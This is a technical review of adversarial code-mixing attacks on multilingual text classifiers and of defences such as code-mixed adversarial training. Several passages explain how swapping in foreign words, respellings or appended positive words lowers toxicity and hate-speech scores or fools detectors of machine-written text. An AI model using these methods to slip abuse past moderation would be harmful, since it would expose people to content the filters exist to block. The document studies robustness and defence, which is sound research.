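| Masked word | Positive | Negative | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.03 | |
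| *pelayanan* (service) | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| *ramah* (friendly) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| *dan* (and) | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| *makanan* (food) | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| *enak* (tasty) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 + 0.47 = 1.02 |

The published formula reverses the second bracket, which is probably a misprint. As printed, the formula would give *enak* a score of 0.55 − 0.47 = 0.08 and rank it below *ramah*, although *enak* is the only word whose removal changes the answer.

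The attack then uses Google Translate to translate a fixed share of the words, $R$, starting with the most important. With $R = 0.4$, it translates two of these five words, and the version mixed with English might be *pelayanan friendly dan makanan nice*. If the new sentence's similarity score with the original is too low, the attack picks other words.

The ranking takes six runs here and works for all four embedded languages because it involves no translations. But the attack never tests whether a particular translation hurts the model's performance. A word can be essential to the answer and still have a translation that the model handles well.

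Adilazuarda and colleagues tested five models on 442 items with five possible emotions and 500 items with three possible sentiments. IndoBERT is a model trained only for Indonesian. The losses are in percentage points of accuracy at $R = 0.4$, averaged over the four embedded languages.

| Model | Emotion, unaltered | Points lost | Sentiment, unaltered | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndoBERT base | 72.42 | 10.19 | 91.00 | 3.00 |
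| IndoBERT large | 75.53 | 10.23 | 94.20 | 3.20 |
| mBERT | 61.14 | 12.96 | 83.00 | 2.65 |
| XLM-R base | 72.88 | 12.65 | 91.53 | 3.94 |
| XLM-R large | 78.26 | 12.37 | 94.07 | 2.67 |

These losses are far smaller than those from Bumblebee, which had fourteen languages to choose from and checked the effect of every replacement. Some replacements in Indonesian text also change nothing, because *murah* ("cheap"), one of the words the attack selected most often, is the same in Javanese, Malay and Sundanese.

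Adilazuarda and colleagues say that most of the selected words are related to the label. This holds for the sentiment task, where about fifteen of the twenty words with the highest selection rates express a judgment, including the Indonesian for "comfortable", "regret", "disappointing" and "bad". It holds much less for the emotion task, where three of the top twenty words mean "love" but others include "use", "already", "car" and "office". Yet the emotion task suffered the larger losses. The models were less accurate on it to begin with, so a smaller disturbance may have been enough to change their answers.

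English words lowered accuracy the least on average. On the emotion task they lowered it by 10.91 points, compared with 11.09 for Sundanese, 11.61 for Malay and 13.09 for Javanese. Adilazuarda and colleagues suggest that the models' web pretraining text contained a good deal of mixed Indonesian and English. That could explain the gap between English and Javanese, but the gap between English and Sundanese amounts to less than one test item. Pretraining on the embedded languages was evidently not enough to prevent the losses, since the multilingual models were pretrained on all four and lost more accuracy on emotion than IndoBERT did.

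Raising $R$ to 0.4 produced the steepest fall in accuracy, and raising it further to 0.8 added little. This is consistent with the ranking putting the most influential words first, but a test with the same number of randomly chosen words would be better evidence. In prompts to language models, replacing only the top-ranked words can be a weak attack. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) ranked words by their contribution to a toxicity score and found that translating only the most toxic ones had less effect than a natural code-mixed prompt.

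### Respelling text that is already mixed

The attacks so far start from a sentence in one language. Das, Basak and colleagues (2022), in *AdvCodeMix*, started from Hindi–English and Bengali–English text that was already mixed, and attacked models that classify its sentiment. They ranked the words with the same importance score, with the second bracket the right way round, and then tried three changes on each word in this order:

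1. Replace a group of letters with one that sounds similar, as in *bhalo* → *valo* (Bengali for "good").
2. Repeat a letter, as in *mafi* → *mafii* (Hindi for "pardon").
3. Switch the word to the other language, as in *byaah* → *wedding*.

The attack stops as soon as the model gives a different answer. If none of the three changes alters the answer, the attack keeps the one that most lowered the probability of the right answer and moves on to the next word. To switch a word's language, a program first identifies the language it is in, because Hindi and Bengali words written in Latin letters can look like English ones. A second program then converts the word back to its own script and translates it.

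Das and colleagues limited the attack to two, four or eight words per sentence. These are the results for mBERT:

| Words changed, at most | Hindi–English F1 | Attack success | Bengali–English F1 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | | 0.91 | |
| 2 | 0.72 | 26.7% | 0.84 | 15.8% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 39.7% | 0.70 | 27.7% |
| 8 | 0.48 | 49.5% | 0.52 | 43.7% |

Eight words is a large share of a sentence, since the Hindi–English sentences average twelve words and the Bengali–English ones fifteen. The results for two words are closer to what a few careless spellings might do. mBERT still held up better than the four other networks tested, one of which fell from an F1 of 0.88 to 0.29 on the Hindi–English data with eight changes.

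These totals don't show how much damage language switching does by itself, because the attack tries it only after both spelling changes have failed to flip the answer, and one sentence can contain all three kinds of change. Das and colleagues report the share of the vocabulary that each technique can alter, which for Hindi–English is 88.5% for similar-sounding letters, 90.5% for repeated letters and 87% for switching. These shares don't measure how often the alteration fools a model. Running the attack three times, with one technique each time, would show how much damage each does by itself.

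Switching can also make a sentence less mixed. In one published example, the attack replaced the English word "gal" with the Hindi *ladki* in a message that already contained much Hindi. The attack's perturbations differ from PolyGloss's in that they include irregular spelling and can undo some of the mixing.

*Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words* (2023) also used sound-based respellings to attack classifiers of code-mixed text. But the more recent *destroR* (2025), which tests Bangla classifiers, leaves romanized Bangla to future work.

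### Adding friendly words in another language

An attacker can also leave the original words alone and add new ones. In *No offence, Bert*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023) appended positive words to abusive messages to lower the score from a toxicity detector. One of their examples is "I hate you" followed by the Russian for "love", "altruistic" and "generous". A recipient who doesn't read Russian understands only the insult. The correct label stays the same because the insult is intact, whereas a bad translation could remove the abuse. The result is only loosely code-mixing, though, because the added words aren't part of the sentence.

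The words come from a list that rates each entry for positivity, and native speakers translated them. An attacker can choose them without access to the detector. One multilingual detector gave the English message a toxicity score of 0.971. Adding nine Turkish words lowered the score to 0.455, nine Russian words lowered it to 0.369, and nine Spanish words lowered it to 0.384, all below the usual threshold of 0.5.

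The attack may not depend on foreign words. Nine positive English words lowered an XLM-R detector's score from 0.97 to 0.41, which is within the range for foreign words. Using another language mainly helps because the recipient is less likely to understand the added words. The evidence is thin, because Berezin and colleagues tested each detector on a single short message, and the scores went up and down as they added words. With Turkish words, for example, the score was 0.541 after four words and 0.731 after six.

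### Mixing without a search

Some attacks on multilingual classifiers don't mix languages. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, trained a paraphrasing model to fool classifiers, using white-box access to them, and penalized the model for leaving the language of the input. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 mix languages but don't search for the most damaging replacements.

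Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, tested XLM-R base as a detector of machine-written text. They replaced words in 1,000 machine-written texts with equivalents in other languages. Of the texts the detector had previously caught, it misclassified 50.58% as human-written when the replacements came from a fixed dictionary of German, Arabic and Russian words, and 47.91% when they came from a translation model. Paraphrasing fooled it more often, at 70.58%. The texts in this dataset average more than 600 tokens, which leaves room for many replacements. Mistranslation is less of a problem here than in inference or sentiment tasks, because a badly chosen foreign word doesn't change the fact that a machine wrote the text.

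Mixing languages without searching for the changes that fool a classifier can also shift its output in a direction that doesn't help an attacker. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, fine-tuned mBERT to score posts for hate speech. Their system allows posts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a human reviewer. They compared its decisions on 3,017 English posts with those on automatically generated Tamil–English versions, many with the Tamil in Latin letters.

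The decision changed for 26.5% of the posts, mostly towards caution. The share sent to review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%, and the share of harmless posts flagged as hateful rose from 6.9% to 10.4%. For example, the system flagged "Pacific Islanders oru racial group indigenous" after allowing the English original. The share of hateful posts it allowed fell from 4.0% to 1.1%. It allowed the mixed version of only 0.3% of the hateful posts it had flagged in English. Someone trying to get abuse past this system would have to search for the unusual mixes that lower the score. For people who mix Tamil and English with no such aim, the more likely harm is a delay or a wrongful flag.

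Other moderation tools can miss more when languages mix. *PolyGuard* (2025) reports that the score of Perspective API, Google's toxicity detector, fell from 53.79 on the English versions of a fixed set of prompts to 32.52 on the code-switched versions.

The table below lists the main attacks. They can't be ranked by the last column because the tasks, the measures and the number of changed words differ.

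| Attack | Access to the model | Source of candidates | Selection rule | Task | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birshert and Artemova, word-level | Loss | Translation model, one word at a time | Random order; keep if the loss does not fall | Travel requests | Whole sentences correct: 83% → 14% (trained on all languages) |
| Birshert and Artemova, phrase-level | Loss | Aligned translations | Random order; keep if the loss does not fall | Travel requests | Whole sentences correct: 83% → 35% (trained on all languages) |
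| Adilazuarda and colleagues | Probabilities | Google Translate | Top 40% of words by importance | Emotion and sentiment | Accuracy: about 10–13 points lower on emotion, 3–4 on sentiment |
| Das and colleagues | Probabilities | Similar-sounding letters, repeated letters, translations | By importance; stop when the answer changes | Sentiment of mixed text | mBERT's F1 with up to eight changes: 0.89 → 0.48 (Hindi–English), 0.91 → 0.52 (Bengali–English) |
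| Berezin and colleagues | None needed to choose words | Translated list of positive words | Append up to nine words | Toxicity detection | Score of one message: 0.97 → 0.37–0.46 |
| Li and colleagues | None | Dictionary or translation model | No search | Detection of machine-written text | Attack success: 51% or 48% |
| Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues | None | Automatic rewriting | No search | Hate-speech moderation | 26.5% of decisions changed, mostly towards caution |

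## Whether the altered sentences keep their meaning and resemble real code-mixing

Every attack that searches for errors counts a success when the model's answer to the altered sentence differs from the correct answer to the original. If a bad translation changes an entailment pair into a neutral one, a model that answers "neutral" is correct, but the attack still counts a success.

### Mistranslations that change the right answer

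Word-by-word machine translation is a risky source of replacements because it ignores the rest of the sentence. Adilazuarda and colleagues list the Indonesian words their attack changed most often, with their translations from Google Translate. *Keren* means "cool" as a compliment, but its Malay replacement, *sejuk*, means cool in temperature, so a restaurant review may no longer read as praise. *Hrs*, a common short form of *harus* ("must"), became *jam* ("hour") in Malay and Javanese, apparently because Google Translate treated it as the English abbreviation. Even a correct translation can mislead when two languages are closely related. The attack replaced *mobil* ("car") with *kereta*, which is right in Malay but means "train" to an Indonesian reader. Adilazuarda and colleagues found most of the translations valid, but they acknowledge that ambiguous words are often mistranslated, which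 changes the meaning.

PolyGloss, Tan and Joty's word-level attack, keeps a dictionary translation of a word only if it also occurs in a translation of the whole sentence. Tan and Joty expect this to remove most wrong senses, since one sentence rarely uses a word in two senses. But a wrong translation can still pass the filter if it translates another word in the sentence. For example, "The letter for Ana was written by Luis" is *La carta para Ana fue escrita por Luis* in Spanish. A dictionary may list both *para* and *por* under "for". Both occur in the Spanish sentence, so the filter would allow *The letter por Ana was written by Luis*, where *por Ana* means "by Ana".

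Bumblebee, their phrase-level attack, depends on its aligner instead. When the aligner matches "the" with the Chinese possessive 的, a reader can usually guess what the phrase should have been. Other errors are harder to undo. In one of Tan and Joty's published examples, the premise is about interest on a loan and the hypothesis is "The lending fund doesn't get all the interest in some cases". The Vietnamese version of the hypothesis replaces "interest" with *sự quan tâm*, which means interest in the sense of attention or concern. A Vietnamese reader could reasonably answer that a premise about loans neither supports nor contradicts a claim about attention. Tan and Joty accept that they cannot guarantee Bumblebee preserves meaning.

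Such errors are unlikely to explain the largest effects. Bumblebee reduced XLM-R large's accuracy on XNLI to 8.18%. Even if bad translations had changed the right answer on a fifth of the items, and the model had given the new right answer every time, its real accuracy would be only about 28%. Smaller effects are less certain. Adilazuarda and colleagues measured a loss of three to four points on sentiment, or between 13 and 20 of their 500 test reviews, and a few mistranslations like *sejuk* could account for much of that.

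### What the translation filter shows

Tan and Joty tested whether PolyGloss succeeded because it used translations with the wrong sense. They ran it without the filter, with the filter, and with the filter and more languages. The table gives accuracy after each attack.

| Model | 13 languages, no filter | 13 languages, filter | 31 languages, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 6.06 | 28.28 | 8.76 |
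| XLM-R base | 2.17 | 12.27 | 3.57 |
| mBERT | 2.15 | 9.24 | 3.11 |
| Unicoder | 1.99 | 11.33 | 3.73 |

With thirteen languages, the filter raises XLM-R large's score by 22 points. Many of the unfiltered attack's successes may have come from wrong senses, or the filter may have left the attack too few candidates, since it keeps only about one per language for each word. Tan and Joty reasoned that adding languages with the filter still in place should make only a minor difference if a shortage of candidates were not the cause. Instead, XLM-R large's score fell by 69%, from 28.28 to 8.76. They conclude that the number of valid candidates causes the difference.

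The test shows that an attack can do this much damage with filtered candidates if it has enough of them, but it doesn't rule out damage from wrong senses in the unfiltered attack, because wrong senses and the number of candidates can both affect accuracy at once. The eighteen added languages also differ from the first thirteen. They include Filipino and Albanian, two of the most damaging languages when Bumblebee embedded them alone, and their filter relies on machine translations instead of professional ones. A cleaner test would use the same thirteen languages and the same number of candidates with and without the wrong senses.

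A more direct test of meaning would be to have bilingual readers answer the altered items, as annotators did for a sample of XNLI's translations. This is practical when an attack embeds one language, but hardly anyone could do it for sentences that may draw on a dozen.

### Similarity ratings and thresholds

Das and colleagues asked volunteers to compare each altered sentence with the original on a scale from 0 (most similar) to 4 (least similar). When the attack on mBERT changed at most two words, the average score was 0.21 for Hindi–English text and 0.14 for Bengali–English text. When it changed up to eight words, the averages were 1.04 and 0.57.

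These are good scores, but they are weak evidence that translation preserved the correct labels. The attack also respells words and repeats letters, and the ratings don't separate these changes from translation. The average can also be good even if a minority of sentences changed meaning, and those may be the ones on which the classifier changed its answer. In one published example, the attack translated "dumb", used as an insult, as *goonga*, which is Hindi for "mute". The sentence still received a rating of 0.125. People may rate two long messages as similar when only one word differs, but in sentiment analysis one word can change the correct label.

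Adilazuarda and colleagues relied on their attack's automatic similarity check. They do not report $\alpha$, the similarity threshold below which the attack picks other words, so it is hard to judge how strict the check was. Das and colleagues had rejected such scores because they knew of no model that could represent code-mixed sentences well enough to compare them. If the model behind the score handles mixed text badly, the check may reject good translations and accept bad ones.

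Adilazuarda and colleagues also had three annotators per language rate the naturalness of 40 sentences from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.94 for English, 3.71 for Sundanese and 3.39 for Javanese. A 4 means a sentence is easy to understand but some words are slightly inaccurate, and a 3 means it is understandable but not correctly used. Accuracy losses increased from English to Sundanese to Javanese, so they may partly reflect worse translations and not only the models' pretraining text.

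### Where bilingual speakers switch

An altered sentence can keep its meaning and still be one that no bilingual would write. Linguists have proposed several rules for where speakers switch languages, and two of them have most influenced programs that generate mixed text. Bhat, Choudhury and Bali (2016) turned both into working programs in *Grammatical Constraints on Intra-sentential Code-Switching*.

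Under the equivalence constraint, a speaker may switch languages only where the grammars of both allow it, and each stretch must be grammatical in its own language. Under the matrix language frame, a speaker may insert words or phrases into the matrix language, but may not insert function words such as "that" or "from" on their own.

Bhat and colleagues use the example "Saturday is boring from that perspective". In Hindi this is *Shanivar neeras hai uss nazariye se*, word for word "Saturday boring is that perspective from". The two theories agree about the first mixed version below and disagree about the others.

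| Mixed sentence | Equivalence constraint | Matrix language frame |
|---|---|---|
| *Shanivar neeras hai* from that perspective | Permitted | Permitted |
| *Shanivar neeras hai* that perspective *se* | Forbidden | Permitted |
| *Shanivar neeras hai* that *nazariye se* | Permitted | Forbidden |

In the second sentence, "that perspective" comes before *se* ("from"), but in English it must follow the preposition, so the equivalence constraint forbids the switch. The matrix language frame allows it because Hindi supplies the structure and the English phrase is inserted whole. In the third sentence, "that" comes before its noun, as both languages require, but it is a function word inserted alone.

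Neither theory fully predicts what speakers accept. Bhat and colleagues asked five Hindi–English bilinguals to rate from 0 to 5 how likely they were to hear or use certain sentences. *Will tum come tomorrow?*, with the Hindi for "you", averaged only 1.8, as the matrix language frame would predict. *Saturday is boring uss nazariye se* averaged 3.6, but individual ratings ran from 1 to 5. Some judges also objected to *neeras* ("boring") as too formal for mixed speech. A dictionary attack can easily make that mistake, because a formal word may be a correct translation. The matrix language frame can also be difficult to apply because, as *A Survey of Code-switching* (2023) notes, linguists cannot always identify the matrix language.

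Bumblebee applies a simplified equivalence constraint, which Tan and Joty took from *Code-Switched Language Models Using Neural Based Synthetic Data from Parallel Sentences* (Winata, Madotto and colleagues, 2019). The constraint requires only the word alignment, which can be drawn as lines joining each word to its translation. Two lines cross if the words come in the opposite order in the other language. For example, English has "is actually", whereas Chinese has 其实是 ("actually is"). The constraint therefore forbids replacing these words one by one to get 是其实, which no Chinese speaker would say.

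The constraint weakens the attack: on the thirteen-language test, Bumblebee lowered XLM-R large's score to 11.31 with it and to 5.22 without it. But Bumblebee enforces the constraint only when a replacement comes from the same language as the word before it. With a dozen languages available, the attack can often avoid the constraint by choosing a third language for the next word. The constraint also doesn't stop an attack from replacing function words on their own, which the matrix language frame forbids.

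Bilinguals can often notice small departures from natural switching. In *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, Sterner and Teufel (2025) altered mixed sentences that people had produced, usually by translating one word next to a switch. For example, *maybe etwas leiser singen* ("maybe sing a bit more quietly") became *maybe a little leiser singen*. Bilinguals tended to identify the original in all eleven language pairs tested. For German and English, five participants did so in 76% to 85% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Some pairs were too easy, though, because a processing error gave the altered version away. A check of German–English pairs found such errors in about a quarter of those built from genuinely mixed, comprehensible sentences. In *Code-Switching and Syntax*, Sterner and Teufel (2025) found that a program with access only to syntax could tell the two versions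 apart as well as bilinguals could. If people can notice when one switch moves by a word, a sentence with several substitutions chosen by a search is unlikely to pass as natural.

Tan and Joty also published some mixed sentences written by bilingual colleagues alongside Bumblebee's versions. For "Everything I say is true", a colleague wrote *我说的都是truth*, a Chinese sentence with one English noun. Bumblebee produced *我说的一切 true*, which has no verb "is" in either language. The colleagues often used the non-English language as the matrix language, the one that supplies the grammar, whereas Tan and Joty's attacks always started from English. This may matter for naturalness, since *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* reports that native speakers rate synthetic text as more natural when the matrix language is not English.

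It is less clear whether replacing phrases is more natural than replacing words. Tan and Joty prefer phrases because speakers borrow them more often, citing work on Arabic advertisements. But *Phrase-Localized Language-Contrastive Guidance* (2026), a speech synthesis study using transcripts of Korean–English conversations, describes single-word insertions as the most common kind of natural code-switching. The answer probably depends on the languages and the setting.

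### What the code-mixing index measures

The usual formula for the code-mixing index treats the most frequent language in a sentence as the matrix language. If the sentence has $N$ words and $t_i$ of them are in language $i$, then

$$\text{CMI} = 100 \times \frac{N - \max_i t_i}{N}$$

*From Human Judgements to Predictive Models* (Kodali, Goel and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of mixing "I conduct research on code-mixing" with Hindi. The first, *main code-mixing par research karta hoon*, has six words, four of them Hindi, so the index is $100 \times (6-4)/6 = 33.3$. The table's last column uses a variant from Winata and colleagues, which adds the number of switch points to the numerator. The first sentence changes language four times, so it scores $100 \times (6-4+4)/6 = 100$.

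| Sentence | Acceptability | CMI | CMI with switch points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *main* code-mixing *par* research *karta hoon* | Acceptable | 33.3 | 100 |
| I do *shodhkarya* on code-mixing | Grammatical but unnatural | 20 | 60 |
| *main* conduct research code-mixing *par* | Unacceptable | 40 | 80 |

The usual index gives the unacceptable sentence the highest score, while the variant ranks the acceptable one first. Neither ranking matches the order of acceptability, and scores from the two formulas can't be compared.

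Kodali and colleagues found the same when they collected ratings for a larger sample of 16,642 Hindi–English sentences, some from social media and some from a generator based on the two linguistic theories. The index had little correlation with the ratings for either group. Most unaltered posts scored well, but the generated sentences were spread across the whole scale, so following a theory of switching is evidently not enough to make a sentence acceptable. For example, all three raters marked down the generated sentence *The final selection will be kiya rajya sarkar ke se*.

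The index also ignores how many languages a sentence contains. PolyGloss's *He vardı yedi hermanas and no brothers in his family* has ten words, seven of them English, so its index is 30. That is not far above the averages of 22.1 and 18.57 for the two natural datasets that Das and colleagues attacked. The index would still be 30 if all three foreign words were Spanish, although a reader would then need to know only two languages instead of three. An attack could therefore match the index of natural text without resembling it. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide for developers, warns that unnatural mixing can score well. *A Two-Way Street* (October 2026), a survey, reports that there is still no trustworthy score for filtering out poor synthetic sentences.

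### Too many languages, and the wrong script

Tan and Joty describe attacks that use many languages as code-mixing taken to the extreme. They also tested combinations that people in a particular region might speak. Under the Bumblebee attack, XLM-R base scored 32.15 with English, Arabic and French, which they associate with Morocco, and 29.12 with English, Hindi and Urdu, which they associate with Kashmir. It scored only 3.53 with all fourteen embedded languages.

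Using fourteen languages makes the attack harsher than natural mixing, but keeping each language in its own script can make it milder. People who mix English with Hindi, Bengali, Marathi or Urdu usually type in Latin letters, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers normally keep their own script. Tan and Joty generally kept the original script for every language to avoid penalizing the models unfairly for arbitrary spellings.

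They tested the effect of this choice with English and Hindi by converting all of Bumblebee's Hindi candidates to Latin letters. XLM-R large's score under attack fell from 61.35 to 41.97, and XLM-R base's fell from 48.62 to 30.01, even though XLM-R's pretraining text had included some romanized Hindi. mBERT lost 14 points and Unicoder lost 19.

The test had no random control in either script, so it does not show how much romanization lowers accuracy without an adversarial search. mBERT labels parts of speech poorly in romanized Hindi, which suggests that the drop can be large. Bumblebee also took its romanized candidates from a dictionary, whereas people improvise their spellings.

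### Whether robust accuracy is a lower bound

These differences matter for Tan and Joty's proposed lower bound, which assumes that the perturbation family $S(x)$ includes natural code-mixed sentences and that the search finds the member on which the model does worst. If both assumptions hold, a model that withstands the attack on an item must also be correct on any code-mixed version people write, provided the right answer stays the same.

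Wider beams raised Bumblebee's success rate slightly, so its search misses some sentences that would have fooled the model. The model's measured score under attack is therefore a little too high to be a safe bound. This is a minor problem compared with natural sentences outside $S(x)$.

This example has 100 test items and a family that contains only dictionary translations into Hindi, written in Devanagari. For half of the items, people write a mixed version that is in the family. For the other half, they use Latin letters and their own spellings, so their versions are outside it. The figures below are invented and assume an exhaustive search.

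| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Items right on every member of $S(x)$ | 60 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| Natural versions inside $S(x)$, right | 40 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Natural versions outside $S(x)$, right | 15 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| All natural versions, right | 55 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

Before training, robust accuracy is 60% but accuracy on natural text is 55%, so robust accuracy is not the lower bound it was supposed to be. Training raises robust accuracy by 16 points but leaves natural accuracy unchanged, because a small gain on the familiar kind of mixing offsets a small loss on the other kind.

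Even if $S(x)$ contained every natural version, raising the bound would not necessarily raise natural accuracy. XLM-R base scored 65.19 on randomly mixed sentences and 3.53 under attack. Its score under attack could rise to 50 while its score on random mixes stayed at 65, and the bound would still hold. People who aren't trying to fool the model will seldom write the worst-case sentence in $S(x)$, so an improvement on that sentence may never affect them.

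Enlarging the family with romanized words, irregular spellings and other word orders, as Das and colleagues did with spelling, would bring in more natural sentences. But it would also give the attack more ways to succeed, which lowers the bound, and a bound near zero gives almost no information about natural accuracy.

Tan and Joty reply that such tests are useful when no suitable annotated data exist. A hundred languages make 4,950 possible pairs, and annotators have labelled mixed text for very few of them. They also cite earlier work by Tan and colleagues, in which an English system that was robust to altered word endings performed better on dialect text. That supports their expectation that robustness can carry over to real text, but the dialect text also varied in its word endings, the same feature the attack altered. For a language pair without labelled data, an attack can still find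 errors, and a bilingual speaker can check that each one is genuine, but these errors don't show how often people who mix those languages will encounter them.

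## Training a classifier on code-mixed sentences

After attacking the models, Tan and Joty tried to make them more robust with code-mixed adversarial training (CAT), which fine-tunes a model on English examples together with mixed versions of the same examples. CAT mixes the languages at random, which is faster than running Bumblebee on the training set. At the speed of its attack on the test set, Bumblebee would take between three and five days on eight graphics processors to go through the 392,702 English training items once, and its sentences would become outdated as the model learned from them.

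### How CAT makes its training sentences

The method has six steps:

1. Count how many replacements each language supplied in Bumblebee's successful adversaries, and turn the counts into proportions. A language that supplied a tenth of the replacements gets a probability of 0.1.
2. For each training example, draw $n$ languages with these probabilities. In inference, the premise and the hypothesis have separate draws.
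3. Translate each sentence into the languages it drew, align the translations with the English and extract the matching phrases, as Bumblebee does.
4. Go through the sentence and replace each phrase, with probability $\rho$, by one of its foreign equivalents.
5. Repeat step 4 until there are $k$ mixed copies. Every copy keeps the original answer.
6. Add the copies to the English examples and fine-tune the model for one epoch, i.e. a single pass through the data.

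Tan and Joty used $n=2$, $\rho=0.5$ and $k=9$. In the earlier example, the premise is "The dog is asleep in the garden" and the hypothesis is "The dog sleeps outside". If the sampled languages are French and German for the premise and Spanish and Turkish for the hypothesis, one of the nine copies might pair *Le chien is asleep im Garten* with *The dog duerme dışarıda*, and the label would still be entailment.

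One of the published training sentences is *Not much has sich innerhalb des Jahrzehnts verändert*, where the German means "changed within the decade". Alignment errors also get into the training data, as in another published sentence, *because a lot trong số họ are are similar*, which repeats "are" after the Vietnamese for "of them".

Code-mixed adversarial training (CAT) uses each original example and nine code-mixed copies of it, so one epoch is as long as the ten epochs that Tan and Joty used for English-only training. Both take about 60,000 steps at 64 examples per step, but CAT also requires translating and aligning the examples first.

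The difference from adversarial training is clearest in the formula. CAT minimizes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\left(L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_{j=1}^{k}L(\theta,x'_j,y)\right)\right], \qquad x'_j\sim Q(x)$$

where $Q(x)$ stands for the random mixing in steps 2 to 4. The inner maximum of the minimax formula has gone, and an average over random mixes has taken its place. Nothing in $Q(x)$ depends on how the model handles the sentence. The attack contributes only the proportions of the languages.

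CAT is thus closer to random data augmentation than to adversarial training in the usual sense. *CoSDA-ML* (2020) had already described a simple version, which replaces randomly chosen words with dictionary translations into randomly chosen languages. CAT takes whole phrases from a translation of the sentence, so they are more likely to have the right sense, and it more often uses languages from successful attacks. Tan and Joty acknowledge that a sampled sentence may not fool the model, and they rely on the number of copies to make up for this.

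### What translation contributes and what mixing adds

Tan and Joty fine-tuned XLM-R base in four ways. One model trained on natural language inference examples in English only. The translate-train model also trained on whole-sentence translations into the same languages that CAT sampled for each example. It is a good baseline for CAT because both models learn from the same foreign text, so the difference between them comes from code-mixing.

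The third model was a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). It has a second classifier trained to identify a sentence's language from the encoder's output, while the encoder is trained to make that classifier fail. "Adversarial" here refers to these opposing objectives, not to altered inputs. The fourth model used CAT.

The table gives accuracy on XNLI. In the second row, the premise and hypothesis are in different languages, but each is entirely in one language. Static adversaries are the sentences Bumblebee generated when attacking the English-only model. The last three rows show adaptive attacks, in which Tan and Joty reran Bumblebee against each model.

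| Test | English only | Translate-train | DANN | CAT | Gain from translations | Further gain from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, all languages | 74.06 | 77.25 | 51.86 | 77.10 | 3.19 | −0.15 |
| Premise and hypothesis in different languages | 66.09 | 72.01 | 35.10 | 75.46 | 5.92 | 3.45 |
| Static adversaries | 3.53 | 29.44 | 33.45 | 50.21 | 25.91 | 20.77 |
| Adaptive, Swahili | 38.54 | 50.53 | 16.02 | 58.58 | 11.99 | 8.05 |
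| Adaptive, Hindi and Urdu | 29.12 | 40.63 | 17.52 | 48.20 | 11.51 | 7.57 |
| Adaptive, all languages | 3.53 | 7.04 | 6.54 | 12.63 | 3.51 | 5.59 |

Translations alone account for more than half of the improvement in every row except the last. This is unsurprising, since the English-only model had not been trained on any inference examples in Swahili or Urdu. Comparing CAT with English-only training would therefore greatly overstate the value of mixing. Against attacks with one or two embedded languages, mixing adds about eight points beyond what the same translations achieve unmixed.

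The language proportions in CAT came from adversaries made from the test set, so a little information about the test set, one proportion per language, leaked into the training. This is unlikely to matter much. The results on XNLI's separate development set were similar, with 77.13 on unaltered items and 52.32 on adversaries made from them.

CAT's clean accuracy is three points higher than the English-only model's, but the translate-train model gained just as much, so the gain comes from the translations. Tan and Joty contrast CAT's result with earlier work in which adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. That work trained on worst cases, which CAT doesn't do, so CAT is weak evidence that models can learn from worst cases without losing clean accuracy. The clean score is also an average over fifteen languages, so gains in other languages could hide a small loss in English.

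### A fresh attack removes most of the protection

On static adversaries, the CAT model is 46.68 points better than the English-only model. When Bumblebee generates new attacks against each model using all the languages, the advantage shrinks to 9.10 points, a loss of about 80% of the apparent protection. With the same change, the translate-train model loses 86% of its gain and DANN loses 90%.

Static adversaries can be misleading, as DANN's results show. DANN scores higher on them than the translate-train model, but it is far worse on unaltered text. Against a new attack with Swahili, it does worse than the model with no protection. Many of the static adversaries no longer work because DANN's outputs differ from the original model's, but new ones are easy to find.

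Retraining a model can raise its accuracy on old adversarial examples without making it more robust. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked BERT, an English encoder, on film reviews by replacing words with synonyms. Accuracy fell from 92.04% to 19.17%. They then fine-tuned BERT twice more, changing only the random seed. The new copies scored 44.98% and 45.63% on the adversarial examples made for the first model, a gain of about 26 points. When Si and colleagues reran the attack against the new copies, they scored 18.73% and 20.26%, close to the first model's result.

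Some of CAT's gain on static adversaries may have the same cause, but it is unclear how much because Tan and Joty did not report scores for a retrained English-only model. Subtracting 26 points from the gain would be wrong, because the synonym attack stops once the answer changes, whereas Bumblebee keeps raising the loss until the end of the sentence. Bumblebee's adversaries may therefore be more likely to fool a retrained copy. The gap of 20.77 points between CAT and translate-train is easier to interpret because the adversaries were not generated against either model.

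The adaptive scores are therefore the better measure of robustness, and Tan and Joty deserve credit for reporting them. They describe the CAT model as more than 1.7 times as robust as the translate-train model. Against the attack with all languages, the CAT model scores 12.63% and the translate-train model scores 7.04%, a difference of less than six points. An attacker with that many languages and enough queries can still defeat the CAT model on most items.

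The protection is much stronger when the attacker can use fewer languages. With English and Swahili, the CAT model keeps 58.58% accuracy under a fresh attack, compared with 38.54% for the English-only model. With English, Hindi and Urdu, the gain is 19 points. These attacks are also more realistic than one with fourteen languages.

The difference is probably due to the size of the perturbation family. Training uses nine mixed copies of each example, with at most two embedded languages per sentence. The full attack can use any of fourteen languages at every position, and a single combination not covered in training is enough for it to succeed.

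Si and colleagues found that wider coverage can help a great deal. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, another English encoder, on longer film reviews and attacked it with a second synonym attack, which they reran for each model. Accuracy under attack was 6.35% after ordinary fine-tuning and 12.50% after they added adversarial examples. They then blended pairs of training examples by taking weighted averages of the encoder's internal representations and of the labels. These blends don't correspond to actual text, but any number of them can be made. Adding them raised accuracy to 51.84%.

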